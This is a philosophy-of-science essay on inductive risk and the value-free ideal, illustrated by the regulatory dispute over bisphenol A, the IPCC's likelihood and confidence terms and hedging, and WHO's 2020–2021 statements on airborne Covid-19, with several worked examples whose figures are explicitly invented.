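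Lambré and colleagues defend their choice by noting that Th17 cells are linked to autoimmune disease and some forms of asthma. They add that changes in sperm, ovaries and uric acid occurred at doses no more than seven times higher. Even without the Th17 result, EFSA's methods would have produced a limit far below BfR's. Leist and colleagues, who wrote for a commission of the German Research Foundation, side with BfR, partly because nobody has independently confirmed the Th17 result. They want agencies to be able to commission an experiment when the evidence is this contradictory. Such an experiment could settle much of the dispute, but until it is done regulators have to decide whether one unconfirmed study is enough to act on.

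According to older data, European adults took in 100 to 400 nanograms of BPA per kilogram of body weight a day from food. This intake is 500 to 2,000 times EFSA's limit, but only half to twice BfR's. EFSA declared a health concern, while BfR asked for newer data on exposure. In 2024, the European Commission then banned BPA in materials that touch food. According to *Bisphenols, Toxic Elements, and Potentially Toxic Elements*, the regulation also covers other bisphenols, to stop manufacturers from replacing BPA with something equally dangerous.

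### A company that fears false positives

Suppose a company thinks that a needless ban would be nine times as bad as a missed hazard, and so requires a probability above 90 per cent before accepting that BPA is harmful. An environmental group that weighs the errors the other way round requires only 10 per cent. Douglas's rule allows both thresholds, because the values affect only how much evidence each side requires. Any company that judges its own product, including a developer of AI models, can make this defence.

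The defence does not cover the choice of an insensitive rat. In the model from the toxicologists' case, researchers with a false positive rate of 5 per cent missed 36 per cent of harmful chemicals. If a strain of rat responds only a tenth as strongly, the average score for a harmful chemical falls from 2 to 0.2, and the false negative rate rises to 93 per cent while the false positive rate stays at 5 per cent. A company that only wanted to avoid false positives would raise the cut-off. Choosing the insensitive rat reduces true positives without reducing false ones, so nobody who counts a missed hazard as a loss can justify the choice by weighing errors. The company would need some other reason, such as a lower price or better records of how the strain normally develops.

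Other choices do trade one error for the other. A company can insist on a stricter significance level or record doubtful growths as harmless, and an environmental group can do the opposite. Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt call the task of separating legitimate from illegitimate influences of values the "new demarcation problem", the old one being to separate science from pseudoscience. Elliott and Richards report that Holman and Wilholt sort the proposed solutions into five groups, one of which relies on the social structure of science, as Longino does. The main proposals for individual researchers concern how they treat the evidence, what they disclose and whose values they use.

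### Shared conventions

In 2009, Wilholt used the BPA studies to argue that bias consists in breaking a shared convention to make a preferred result more likely. Scientists rely on far more results than they can check, so they need to know roughly how often their colleagues will be wrong in each direction. Conventions such as the 5 per cent significance level give them this knowledge. Another level might have served equally well if everyone had used it, but a researcher who secretly uses her own level misleads everyone who trusts her. On this view, a company that fears false positives may argue for a stricter convention, but it may not apply one privately.

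This explains why a private standard is harmful even if the values behind it are reasonable. On this view, an environmental group that quietly used a 20 per cent level would be as much at fault as the company. Outsiders can also check a study against the convention without asking about motives.

The account is less helpful when conventions conflict. The industry's defenders could say that its studies followed official test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice, a code for running and documenting safety tests. Many academic studies did not, but *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023) notes that EFSA included studies outside the guidelines, under a protocol it had fixed in advance. The academics were careless by one convention, while by another the companies used tests that could not detect the effects they were looking for. A convention can also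 be bad for everyone, and breaking it openly may then be an improvement.

The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows that two agencies can follow their own rules and reach opposite verdicts. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. IARC considered only publicly available evidence, which included studies of commercial weedkillers with other ingredients. EFSA assessed glyphosate by itself and also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted. The opposite verdicts do not prove that either agency was biased, or even that the two would have required different amounts of evidence for the same claim. Wilholt's account cannot show which verdict a government should follow, because each agency could reach its verdict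 without breaking its own conventions.

### Epistemic values first

Daniel Steel and Kyle Whyte proposed in 2012 that non-epistemic values may influence research as long as they do not override epistemic ones. A toxicologist may let concern for health decide between two equally accurate methods, but she may not choose a less accurate method because she likes its results. Under this rule, testing bisphenol A on a rat strain insensitive to estrogen is illegitimate even if every laboratory does it.

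The rule must also cover what researchers publish. A company that runs five sound tests on a harmful chemical, each with a 36 per cent chance of missing the harm, has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one result showing no effect. If it publishes only such results, it misleads readers even though its method was acceptable.

The rule would forbid too much if applied strictly. For example, toxicologists use 50 rats per group instead of 215 mainly to save money, which makes their results less accurate. The rule can only apply to alternatives that researchers could reasonably afford and ethically use, and people with different values will disagree about what is reasonable. The rule also does not favor either EFSA or BfR, since both could cite epistemic reasons. Elliott and Richards point out that scientists may also disagree about how to weigh epistemic values, and that these disagreements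 need managing too when the results affect society.

### Disclosure and democratic values

Another proposal is that scientists should be open about their value judgments, so that readers can decide whether to trust the results. The BPA case gives this some support. EFSA explained its safety factor of 2, so readers could see that it was a choice and multiply the limit by 2 if they disagreed. Critics could object to the use of the CD-SD rat because the published papers named it.

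But naming a rat strain does not help readers much if they do not know that it may be insensitive. Stephen John argues that transparency can also do harm, by making the public distrust sound research or by giving researchers an incentive to use inferior methods. A toxicologist who expects hostile readers might choose a familiar test over a better one. Disclosure also does not make a choice acceptable. If a company announced that it required 99 per cent certainty before calling its product harmful, regulators would know to discount its verdict but would still not have one they could use.

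Andrew Schroeder wants scientists who must rely on values to use those of the public or its representatives, not their own. Kristen Intemann similarly holds that values are legitimate when they serve aims that a society has democratically endorsed. A company's fear of losing sales would not qualify, but public concern about food prices might. The proposal also restrains scientists with better motives, because a toxicologist who cares more about health than her fellow citizens do may not impose that preference through her findings.

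It is often hard to say what the public values. Karen Kovaka doubts that anyone can measure public values in a way that reflects their diversity and still guides the many judgments in research. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín adds that the people a field of science affects often have conflicting values. A parliament could plausibly tell EFSA whether to accept a 50 or a 10 per cent chance of missing a harmful effect, but it could hardly have a view on how to classify each doubtful slide. Majorities can also be unjust, or indifferent to a minority that bears most of the risk. Philip Kitcher proposes asking what people would choose if they were well informed and understood the perspectives of everyone affected, but scientists would then have to guess the outcome of a discussion that never took place.

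Democratic values seem most useful for a few large choices that officials can make in advance, such as the safety factor, but they cannot be used to settle whether extra Th17 cells make people ill.

### Accurate results and usable ones

So far, the reason for letting values into science has been the consequences of error. Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan gave a different reason in 2014, now called the aims argument. Scientists who work for regulators need results that are usable as well as accurate. When they compare methods of assessing risk, they should therefore also consider how quickly each method works and how easily laboratories can standardise it.

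For example, suppose 100 untested chemicals are on the market, 20 of them harmful. An agency could use a slow method that assesses 10 chemicals a year and is right 95 per cent of the time, or a quick one that assesses all 100 but is right only 85 per cent of the time.

| Method | Harmful chemicals found in the first year | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Quick | 17 | 12 |

The quick method finds about 15 more harmful chemicals but also raises nearly 12 more false alarms. For the first year, it is the better method if leaving a harmful chemical on the market for that year is at least 0.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Steel and Whyte's rule seems to forbid choosing it on those grounds, since that would put speed ahead of accuracy. Wendy Parker, who defends a form of the value-free ideal, suggests making such decisions when choosing the problem to study. The agency could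 ask which chemicals fail a quick test with known error rates, and scientists could answer that question without consulting their values. This works well here as long as officials remember that failing the test is not the same as being harmful.

Manuela Fernández Pinto and Dan Hicks argue that because regulatory science aims to protect health, scientists may interpret ambiguous data in ways that serve that aim. Steel has warned that arguments of this kind could lead to corruption, because if other aims can take priority over truth, a scientist might ignore evidence to make money or promote a political cause.

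Greg Lusk and Elliott have given three replies, which Elliott summarises. One is that scientists can often serve both kinds of aim at once. This is true of many projects, but it does not help when the aims conflict. Another is that people who sacrifice truth to other aims usually defeat their own purposes, because science is useful to them only while it is reliable. This applies much more to science as a whole than to a single company, which can profit from the reputation that other researchers have earned. The plastics industry, for instance, paid for a review by the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis that called the evidence for low-dose effects of BPA very weak. In *Bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Hughes (2006) complain that the review covered only 19 of the many available studies. Even if the industry had no influence on that selection, it benefited from Harvard's reputation.

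Their remaining reply is that scientists have a duty to be honest. If the people who receive a result expect scientists to have put accuracy first, scientists must either do so or make it very clear that they had other priorities. This is the best of the three replies because it does not depend on the company's interests. An agency that publishes the error rates of its quick test is honest, and a company that reports "no effect" from rats it knows to be insensitive is not. The duty also applies to toxicologists who want to protect the public. If they read ambiguous slides as tumours for that reason, they should say so.

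## Climate projections: can hedging keep values out?

A toxicologist who makes a value judgment by reading ambiguous slides as tumours can disclose it. Gregor Betz thinks that scientists can avoid such judgments altogether by claiming only what their evidence puts beyond reasonable doubt. His main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its authors use a standard vocabulary to state how uncertain each finding is.

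### The IPCC's vocabulary

The IPCC has two scales. One gives a numerical meaning to ordinary words for likelihood.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | 50–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
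| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, points out that the probability bands overlap. "Likely" includes everything that is "very likely", so an author who thinks an event is 95 per cent probable can truthfully call it "likely", but her readers then learn less than she knows.

The other scale measures confidence. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the IPCC's methods, authors set the confidence level based on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. The levels run from very low to very high. The philosopher Dethier (2023) says that a confidence level often qualifies a likelihood, so authors can have high confidence that something is merely likely. He adds that the IPCC kept this approach in its latest report.

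In 2013 the IPCC applied both scales to climate sensitivity, the amount the earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It judged this warming likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence), extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence) and very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence).

"Likely" leaves up to a 34 per cent chance that the true figure lies outside the range. A government that treats 4.5°C as the maximum may therefore prepare for too little warming. If the authors had widened the range until they were virtually certain it contained the true figure, they would have misled fewer governments but told all of them less about what to prepare for.

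The two statements about high values show the same trade-off. If there is at least a 66 per cent chance that the figure is between 1.5 and 4.5°C, there is at least a 66 per cent chance that it is below 6°C, and the authors had high confidence in that. They had only medium confidence in the stronger claim that the chance of it being below 6°C is at least 90 per cent.

Even the stronger claim is imprecise. Suppose a government can take a precaution that would prevent the damage from warming above 6°C, and the damage would cost 20 times as much as the precaution. It should take the precaution if the probability of such warming exceeds 1/20, or 5 per cent. "Very unlikely" covers probabilities from 0 to 10 per cent, so the government can't tell from the term whether to act. Officials who read it as "practically impossible" risk a disaster, while those who assume the full 10 per cent may pay for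 a precaution they don't need.

Authors also have to decide what to leave out. The IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise left out rapid changes in the flow of ice. This kept guesses about a poorly understood process out of the figures, but a planner who mistook the top of the range for the worst case could build a sea wall too low. In 2021 the IPCC described high outcomes that it could not rule out. That wording protects against false reassurance, and it is weak enough that it is unlikely to be false. But a planner might treat a bare possibility as a forecast and build an unnecessary wall.

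### Betz's defence

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, grants that his opponents would have a strong argument if scientists had to answer policy questions with plain hypotheses, such as that dioxin causes cancer or that a certain dose is safe. But he denies that scientists have to give plain answers. They can hedge in several ways:

- They can report a range of values, or the results of several models.
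- They can call an outcome possible, plausible or unlikely.
- They can make a conclusion conditional on an assumption, as in "if there is no threshold, this dose causes one extra cancer per million people".
- They can say that they do not understand a process well enough to predict it.

Toxicologists would thus report what both dose-response models imply for dioxin and let regulators decide how much risk to accept. Betz supports this division of labour because he thinks elected institutions, not a handful of experts, should set collective goals in a democracy.

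Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities, and Douglas objected that a reported probability may itself be wrong. Betz agrees that some probabilities are too uncertain to report. But he thinks Douglas needs the stronger claim that every hedged statement carries a substantial risk of error, and he considers that plainly false. Scientists can weaken a claim until it is as well confirmed as the facts that decision makers rightly take for granted, such as that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia. Such facts could in principle be wrong, but no sensible official worries about them. At the extreme, scientists can say that they do not know what a policy would do, and that statement may be quite certain.

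Betz finds the same strategy in the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the best case, authors can give a full probability distribution for a quantity. With less knowledge, they give the probability of an event or a range, then a range without a probability, then only an order of magnitude or, with still less knowledge, the direction of change. In the worst case, they report that the process is poorly understood. On Betz's reading, experts who cannot agree on a range should move down to an order of magnitude. He claims only that the guidance shows how scientists could avoid arbitrary choices, not that the IPCC always follows it.

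### Fitting a belief to a scale

Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Rudner assumed that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. Steele generalises this to the assumption that scientists must communicate in a particular form. A fixed scale of words is one such form, and it can force a scientist to choose between words even when she is only trying to report what she believes.

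Suppose an IPCC author thinks the probability that droughts will become more frequent in some region is about 66 per cent. This is on the border between "about as likely as not" and "likely", so her evidence does not favour either term. Readers who take each term to mean the middle of its band will read the first as 50 per cent and the second as 83 per cent, although the author believes neither. She has a reason to write "likely" if she thinks it would be worse for the region to run out of water than to build an unnecessary reservoir, and a reason to write "about as likely as not" if she thinks the opposite.

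She could avoid this particular border by writing "more likely than not". The IPCC's guidance also allows her to give a narrower numerical interval when the evidence justifies it. If she writes "60 to 70 per cent", readers who take its middle will understand 65 per cent. She may still wonder whether the interval should start at 55, but that would move the middle by only 2.5 points, whereas the choice between the two terms moved it by 33.

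A finer scale therefore makes the choice less important but does not remove it. Betz would recommend the wider interval, but the author then has to decide how wide it must be. Stephen John makes a related complaint in his reply to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, arguing that the IPCC cannot avoid having to "translate" claims.

### How modelling priorities affect probabilities

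Most numerical predictions of climate change come from computer models, which have to simplify. For example, clouds are too small for most climate models to represent individually, so modellers approximate their combined effect. To find out how much these simplifications matter, scientists compare the results of many models, or of one model run with many different settings. This collection of runs is called an ensemble, and some methods turn the spread of its results into probabilities.

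Eric Winsberg, who developed part of his argument with Justin Biddle, claims that social values unavoidably influence these probabilities. Parker reconstructs his reasoning in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*. The probabilities depend on the models, which depend on choices that their builders made over decades, such as which physical process to add next. Often no scientific reason was decisive, so values influenced the choice. For example, modellers care more about predicting surface temperature and drought than about the height of a particular pressure level in the atmosphere, because temperature and drought matter more to people.

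Scientists can sometimes correct for this kind of influence. If doctors know that a test gives too many false positives, they can allow for that when they interpret a positive result. Winsberg thinks climate scientists cannot do the same, because other people made many of the choices long ago, the effect of each choice depends on the others, and no one is expert in every part of a model.

Parker replies that social values need not fill the gap. A team may add one process before another because it already has the code or understands that process best. This is plausible, and it weakens Winsberg's claim about how models came to be as they are. It does less to answer Douglas, who would say that modellers ought to consider the foreseeable consequences of a choice even if they made it for convenience.

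In her other reply, she argues that scientists do not understand the climate well enough to justify a probability of 0.38 rather than 0.37 or 0.39, so they should use coarser estimates such as the IPCC's bands. A change to the models would then often make no difference to the reported uncertainty, but near the edge of a band, even a small change could move a finding into a different band. Suppose that 16 of 20 models predict more than 2°C of warming in some region, and that scientists take this share as the probability. If different priorities had changed the results of two of these models, the share would have fallen from 80 to 70 per cent, but both figures count as "likely". If only 14 models had predicted so much warming to begin with, the same change would have reduced the share from 70 to 60 per cent, and the finding would no longer have been "likely".

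The IPCC does more than count models. In 2007 it judged that, for each emissions scenario, warming by the end of the century was likely to fall between 40 per cent below and 60 per cent above the average of the leading models. If the average were 3°C, the range would run from 1.8 to 4.8°C. Several individual studies had given narrower ranges a 90 per cent probability, but the IPCC called its wider range only likely. It had allowed for the models' known faults, which is roughly what Winsberg said scientists could not do, though it did so approximately and by judgment. Parker notes that the IPCC did not describe in detail how it arrived at the ranges, so readers cannot easily tell what influenced that judgment.

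Parker contrasts this caution with a prominent 2009 ensemble study by Murphy and colleagues, written for people planning for climate change. The researchers advised users that they could generally rely on the distribution between the 10 and 90 per cent levels, but admitted elsewhere in their report that they had left out some significant sources of uncertainty. Parker thinks that experts who do this are offering figures they do not fully believe.

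She concedes that neither of her replies refutes Winsberg, but they show that he exaggerates how much social values affect estimates of uncertainty through the models. She also thinks the older worry about errors in the estimates themselves fits climate science well, because it applies to coarse estimates as much as to precise ones.

### Too many choices to defer

In 2017 Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown argued that scientists cannot defer all their value-laden choices to policy makers, because the choices are too numerous and too complex. Brown adds that an early choice may have different consequences from the final conclusion. An official's decision about how much evidence to require for a conclusion about drought does not settle how modellers should represent clouds.

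A model that depends on only 20 choices with two options each has 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible versions. At one run an hour, a computer would take about 120 years to try them all.

Betz can answer that policy makers do not have to accept any of these choices. Scientists can vary the ones that seem important, see how much the results change, and report a range wide enough to allow for the rest. He admits that they may lack the time or resources to find every uncertainty, but he regards this as a practical obstacle to reaching the ideal, not a reason to stop aiming at it.

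Hedging answers the claim that officials would have to become climate modellers, but scientists still have to decide what to vary. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, ask which models they should include and how many. A team that can do only 50 runs might look for settings that produce extreme warming, which is more useful to people who fear a catastrophe, or try to narrow the central estimate, which is more useful to people who fear wasting money. The team could widen its range to allow for the runs it did not make, but it would have to guess by how much. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, report a further difficulty raised by Rune Nyrup, that scientists may not notice all the values in their choices and so cannot fully compensate for them.

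### When a hedged claim becomes useless

Ward and Creel also suggest that, to make a climate projection as certain as "coal burns", scientists might have to say that the average surface temperature will change by between −5 and 15°C over the next century. No government could make plans with such a range. Elliott and Brown conclude that scientists have to trade certainty against usefulness, and that deciding how far to hedge is therefore a value judgment. Mathias Frisch uses a principle of Elliott's to argue that scientists who commit only to a heavily hedged claim may be shifting their responsibility onto others, because they withhold a judgment that policy makers need.

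Betz anticipates part of this complaint. He points out that weak claims can matter a great deal to people who want to avoid the worst case. An engineer choosing a site for a nuclear power station wants to know how high a flood could be, even if nobody can tell her how probable it is. But most decisions also require some idea of what is likely, since a town with a limited budget, for example, cannot protect itself against everything that could happen.

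Scientists can soften the trade-off by reporting several ranges at once. Suppose hydrologists expect a river's highest flood in the next 50 years to reach the following levels (the figures are invented).

| Probability that the range contains the highest flood | Range |
|---|---|
| 66% | 4–5 metres |
| 90% | 3.5–6 metres |
| 99% | 3–8 metres |

Reporting only the first range would often mislead people, and reporting only the last would hide what the hydrologists know about the middle. If they report all three, the owner of a car park can prepare for 5 metres and the owner of a chemical works for 8, without either having to accept the hydrologists' view of how bad a flood would be.

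This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that scientists must choose a single degree of caution, but it works less well where knowledge is poorest. Floods of 7 or 8 metres are rare, so the hydrologists have little data about them, and a mistake about them would do the most harm. The hydrologists may also have to pick one range for a summary, which is all that many officials will read. Ward and Creel cite Zeynep Pamuk's warning that value-free advice could become too complex for non-experts to understand.

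Betz might say that scientists should then leave out the doubtful range and report only that higher floods are possible. But scientists can't tell from the standard "beyond reasonable doubt" when a range has become too doubtful to publish. Dan Hicks argues that what counts as a reasonable doubt is itself a value judgment. This hardly matters for "coal burns", which nobody seriously doubts, but it does matter for the 8-metre flood.

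Ward and Creel still defend hedging, but on different grounds. They draw on the view in political philosophy that governments may coerce people only for reasons everyone can assess. If a scientific claim depends on a contested view about which error is worse, citizens who reject that view have no access to its justification. A weaker claim may depend only on standards that citizens share. On this account, scientists have a reason to remove contested judgments from what they tell the public, but no reason to keep hedging until every claim is as certain as "coal burns". This aim is more realistic than Betz's, but it gives up the idea that hedging can make science value-free.

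### How readers understand the terms

Hedging also depends on readers understanding roughly what the author meant by "very likely". The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested this with sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, including one that said heat waves and heavy rain would very likely continue to become more frequent. According to DeSmog's *Scientists losing war of words over climate change* (2009), 223 volunteers estimated the probability that each sentence conveyed. They tended to underestimate it, and three quarters of them took "very likely" to mean less than 90 per cent. Their estimates differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions even when they had the definitions in front of them.

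Misunderstanding a term like "very likely" can change a decision. Suppose a city council would open cooling centres if the chance of more heat waves were above 80 per cent, and the IPCC reports that more heat waves are "very likely". The IPCC uses that term for a chance of at least 90 per cent, so the council should open the centres. If the councillors take it to mean 70 per cent, they will not, even though the scientists reported their uncertainty correctly.

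Other psychologists have found that how people interpret such phrases also depends on how common and how severe the event is. They may therefore take the same word to mean one probability for a light shower and another for a hurricane. People disagree more about what "likely" means than about what "unlikely" means.

John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, worries that if scientists say insecticides are "extremely likely" to harm bees, people will probably hear that they do harm bees, and that if scientists say the harm is "unclear", people will hear that there is none. Budescu's volunteers made the opposite mistake with strong terms, which they took to be weaker than intended. John's examples are therefore not a reliable guide to how readers will react, but he is right that scientists share responsibility for misunderstandings they can foresee.

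IPCC authors do not all use the scales the same way. *Confidence Levels and Likelihood Terms in IPCC Reports*, a survey of these authors, found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than experts in other fields and followed it more often.

Printing the numbers next to the words would probably help, because readers would not have to look them up, and it would require no value judgment from scientists. But an author who knows that many readers will still take "very likely" to mean 70 per cent has to decide how hard to try to correct them, and this depends on what would happen if they acted on the wrong figure.

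*Making Uncertainties Explicit*, a chapter on Jeffrey's proposal, sensibly argues that scientists can leave value judgments to others only where their methods add little uncertainty and where people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate what they report. Unlike a climate projection for 2100, a forecast of tomorrow's rain comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past days and the public hears such forecasts all the time.

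### Fixed standards for public claims

Betz wants scientists to weaken their claims until the evidence is strong enough to support them. John focuses on how strong the evidence must be before scientists make a claim in public. He distinguishes floating standards, which vary with how bad an error would be, from fixed ones. Rudner and Douglas favour floating standards. John thinks these suit private communication, meaning communication with a known audience. A scientist who advises a regulator, for example, can find out what the regulator might do and how bad each mistake would be.

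Scientists who publish a paper cannot fit their claims to the needs of every reader, because they do not know who will read it or for what purpose. John argues that people can have a duty only if they are able to fulfil it, so scientists cannot have a duty to do this. He concludes that public claims should meet a fixed, high standard.

Boulicault and Schroeder (2021), in *Public Trust in Science*, explain why scientists should need strong evidence before they announce a result. Suppose a scientist who is very worried about losing wild bees announces that an insecticide is killing them as soon as she is 90 per cent sure. A reader who worries more about poor harvests might want near-certainty first. He would have good reason not to rely on her announcement, even if he admits that she knows far more about bees. If scientists announced only what they were almost certain of, both kinds of reader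 could rely on them without investigating anyone's values.

But scientists who follow this rule will often say nothing when some of their readers ought to act. Jeffrey had already objected that a threshold of evidence strict enough for a children's vaccine is too strict for one meant for monkeys. Delay makes the problem worse. Suppose an insecticide is 70 per cent likely to be destroying wild bees, and biologists would need six more years of fieldwork to reach 95 per cent. A regulator who considers losing the bees four times as bad as a needless ban should act at any probability above 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. She should therefore ban the insecticide now. If she waits for scientists to make a public claim, she will wait six years, and there may be few bees left by then.

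John's main case is a dispute about neonicotinoid insecticides. A 2013 review for the British environment department, DEFRA, concluded that they did not affect bees under normal circumstances, though it could not exclude rare effects. John observes that the reviewers required very strong evidence of harm without explaining why, despite the obvious danger of missing it. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed the same literature and found that three common neonicotinoids posed significant risks to wild bees. Its scientists were also careful not to go far beyond the evidence, and John attributes the disagreement to how the two groups interpreted the data. High standards of evidence did not make the experts agree, and in Britain they led to a conclusion that readers could easily mistake for proof of safety.

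John can reduce the harm from delay because his rule for public claims leaves scientists free to use floating standards when they advise a regulator privately. He has also argued that governments should sometimes act on claims that scientists have not established. This would help a country whose regulator has good advisers, but would do less for farmers, small organisations and poorer governments, which may have to rely on published research alone.

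If biologists may hedge, they can say publicly that an insecticide is "likely" to be destroying wild bees without waiting six years. They can apply a high standard of evidence to that weaker statement, much as the IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Cautious readers can rely on the statement, and readers with more to lose can act on it immediately. Combining Betz's proposal with John's is better than using either alone, because scientists can also use the high standard to judge when they have hedged enough.

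Hedging still doesn't settle what to do about possibilities that scientists understand too poorly to give any probability with confidence. Under a strict standard, scientists would leave such possibilities out, as the IPCC left rapid changes in ice flow out of its 2007 range. They could instead add that a high outcome is possible, as the IPCC did in 2021. That statement may be beyond reasonable doubt, but so are many other statements about what is possible, and a summary for governments has room for only a few of them. A large rise in sea level deserves a place, unlike an equally uncertain change in the height of a pressure level, because so many people live near the coast.

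## Airborne Covid-19: the case for keeping values out of science

Early in 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) had to decide what to tell the public about another poorly understood possibility, that the new coronavirus could spread through the air. In March it announced that Covid-19 was not airborne, and it did not plainly call the virus airborne until December 2021. Critics of the value-free ideal can object that WHO gave too little weight to the harm a mistake could do. Defenders can answer that WHO should simply have reported the evidence and left the decisions to governments. Several of them also argue that the ideal protects public trust and democracy, which matter in a pandemic.

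### How WHO's wording changed

On 23 March 2020, WHO's regional director for South-East Asia said that airborne spread "has not been reported". According to M3 India's *No reports of COVID-19's airborne spread*, Chinese authorities had raised the possibility that people could catch the virus from aerosols (particles fine enough to float) during long exposure in a fairly closed space, such as an intensive care unit.

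WHO's *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a scientific brief of 27 March, described the virus as spreading through contact and respiratory droplets. On this account, people catch it from someone within a metre who coughs or sneezes, or from a contaminated surface. But WHO accepted that airborne transmission might be possible during certain medical procedures, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe.

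WHO was much less cautious the next day in a Twitter message, *FACT* (2020). It stated that Covid-19 "is NOT airborne" because the droplets are "too heavy to hang in the air", and advised people to keep one metre apart, disinfect surfaces and wash their hands. On 29 March WHO revised the scientific brief, now describing the virus as spreading "primarily" through droplets and contact.

In July 2020, 239 scientists published a letter urging WHO to be more forthcoming. *Emerging evidence of airborne transmission of coronavirus*, a notice from Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), reports that WHO then confirmed there was "emerging evidence" of airborne transmission. *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (Lewis, 2022) reports that WHO first called the virus airborne on 23 December 2021, when it quietly edited a page on its website. The new text described both short-range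 infection and "long-range airborne transmission" in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms.

### Absence of evidence

The director's statement that airborne spread had not been reported could be true even if the virus was airborne. To conclude that the virus was not airborne, WHO also needed reason to think investigators would have noticed airborne spread.

WHO cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China, in which nobody had reported airborne transmission. Suppose an official initially thinks it 50 per cent likely that airborne spread is common. If investigators would have had a 95 per cent chance of noticing it, the lack of reports lowers the probability to 0.05/1.05, or about 5 per cent. But when someone falls ill after sitting near a patient, investigators may be unable to tell whether a large droplet or a fine particle carried the virus. If they would have had only a 10 per cent chance of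 noticing airborne spread, the probability falls to 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent. A large number of cases does not help if the same difficulty kept investigators from noticing airborne spread in all of them.

Researchers had also detected the virus in air samples. WHO pointed out that finding its genetic material does not prove that the virus can still infect anyone. This was a good reason to deny that the samples established airborne spread, but it was not evidence against such spread.

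Others repeated the mistake. CITE, a Zimbabwean news organisation, reproduced WHO's message in a fact-check and supported it by reporting that preliminary studies had found "little evidence to prove" that the virus was airborne.

### What each side would have advised

If WHO wrongly denied airborne spread, people would keep a metre apart, disinfect door handles and still infect one another in closed rooms. If it wrongly announced airborne spread, governments might waste money on ventilation, and worried people might buy masks that hospitals needed. Pauline Macaraeg of the Philippine news site Rappler reports that WHO wanted health workers to have priority for medical masks. In January it had considered masks in public places unnecessary, for lack of evidence that they prevent infection, but on 3 April it said that cloth masks might help reduce the spread.

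May Chu, a professor of epidemiology, told Nature that WHO tends to be conservative in its recommendations, to avoid putting out information that later proves incorrect. But a denial can also prove incorrect, and WHO appears to have required strong evidence before saying that the virus was airborne but much weaker evidence before denying it.

Supporters of the argument from inductive risk would set each evidential threshold by how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an official thinks it 30 per cent likely that airborne spread is common. Opening windows does little harm, so failing to recommend it when it is needed might be 19 times as bad as recommending it needlessly. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent, so she should recommend it. Telling everyone to wear a medical mask could leave nurses without any. If the two errors are equally bad for masks, the threshold is 50 per cent, so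 she should wait.

She needs a separate threshold for announcing that the virus is not airborne. If false reassurance is 19 times as bad as needless worry, she should be at least 95 per cent sure before announcing it. She is only 70 per cent sure, so she should not. These figures are invented, but they show that someone can have too little evidence either to recommend masks for everyone or to rule out airborne spread.

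Jeffrey would say that WHO should have reported the probability of airborne spread and let each government use it to decide what to do with its own supply of masks. If nobody could justify a number, Betz would recommend hedging. For example, WHO could have said that nobody had reported airborne spread outside hospitals, but that existing studies might have missed it. WHO broke the rules of both sides in its Twitter message by claiming more than the evidence supported when an error could kill people.

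The two sides still disagree about practical advice. A probability alone is not enough to decide whether people should keep one metre apart or two, because two metres would be safer but more disruptive. A government with its own epidemiologists could choose a distance itself, but many governments, and most people who read the message, depended on WHO. Supporters of inductive risk have the better case here, because WHO had to give advice as well as report evidence, and nobody can choose how cautious to make advice without weighing its drawbacks.

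Greenhalgh and colleagues argue in *How Covid-19 spreads* that inaccurate accounts of transmission shaped a flawed policy response, with tragic consequences. They wrote with hindsight, but WHO could have seen at the time that the lack of any mention of airborne spread in the Chinese reports was weak evidence against it.

### Du Bois on trust

The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois gave a political reason for scientists to keep their values out of their reports. *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal* (Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht, 2023) summarises his argument, which Liam Kofi Bright reconstructed in 2018. Du Bois thought the immediate aim of science is to find the truth, and its further aim is to help a democracy make sound policy. He argued that elected officials can use scientific results only if the public trusts scientists, and that scientists can win that trust only if they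 seek nothing but the truth in their work. He also thought people make better decisions when scientists give them all the available information rather than filter it through their own preferences.

Du Bois objected when scientists let political motives shape their reports, even if he shared their politics.

His argument has some force in a pandemic. If people suspected that WHO had denied airborne spread to save masks for hospitals, they would have had a reason to doubt its next statement, whether or not the suspicion was correct. Even people who agreed that nurses should have masks first would have had this reason, because they too would want to know how the virus spreads.

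Torsten Wilholt replied to Du Bois in 2023 that scientists can accept the argument from inductive risk and still seek only truth. They have to balance the danger of believing something false against the danger of missing something true, and they can't settle that balance by aiming at truth alone. Wilholt is right, but his point leaves Du Bois's practical advice largely intact. Scientists can still report their uncertainty, and the public can see what the scientists know without first agreeing on which error is worse.

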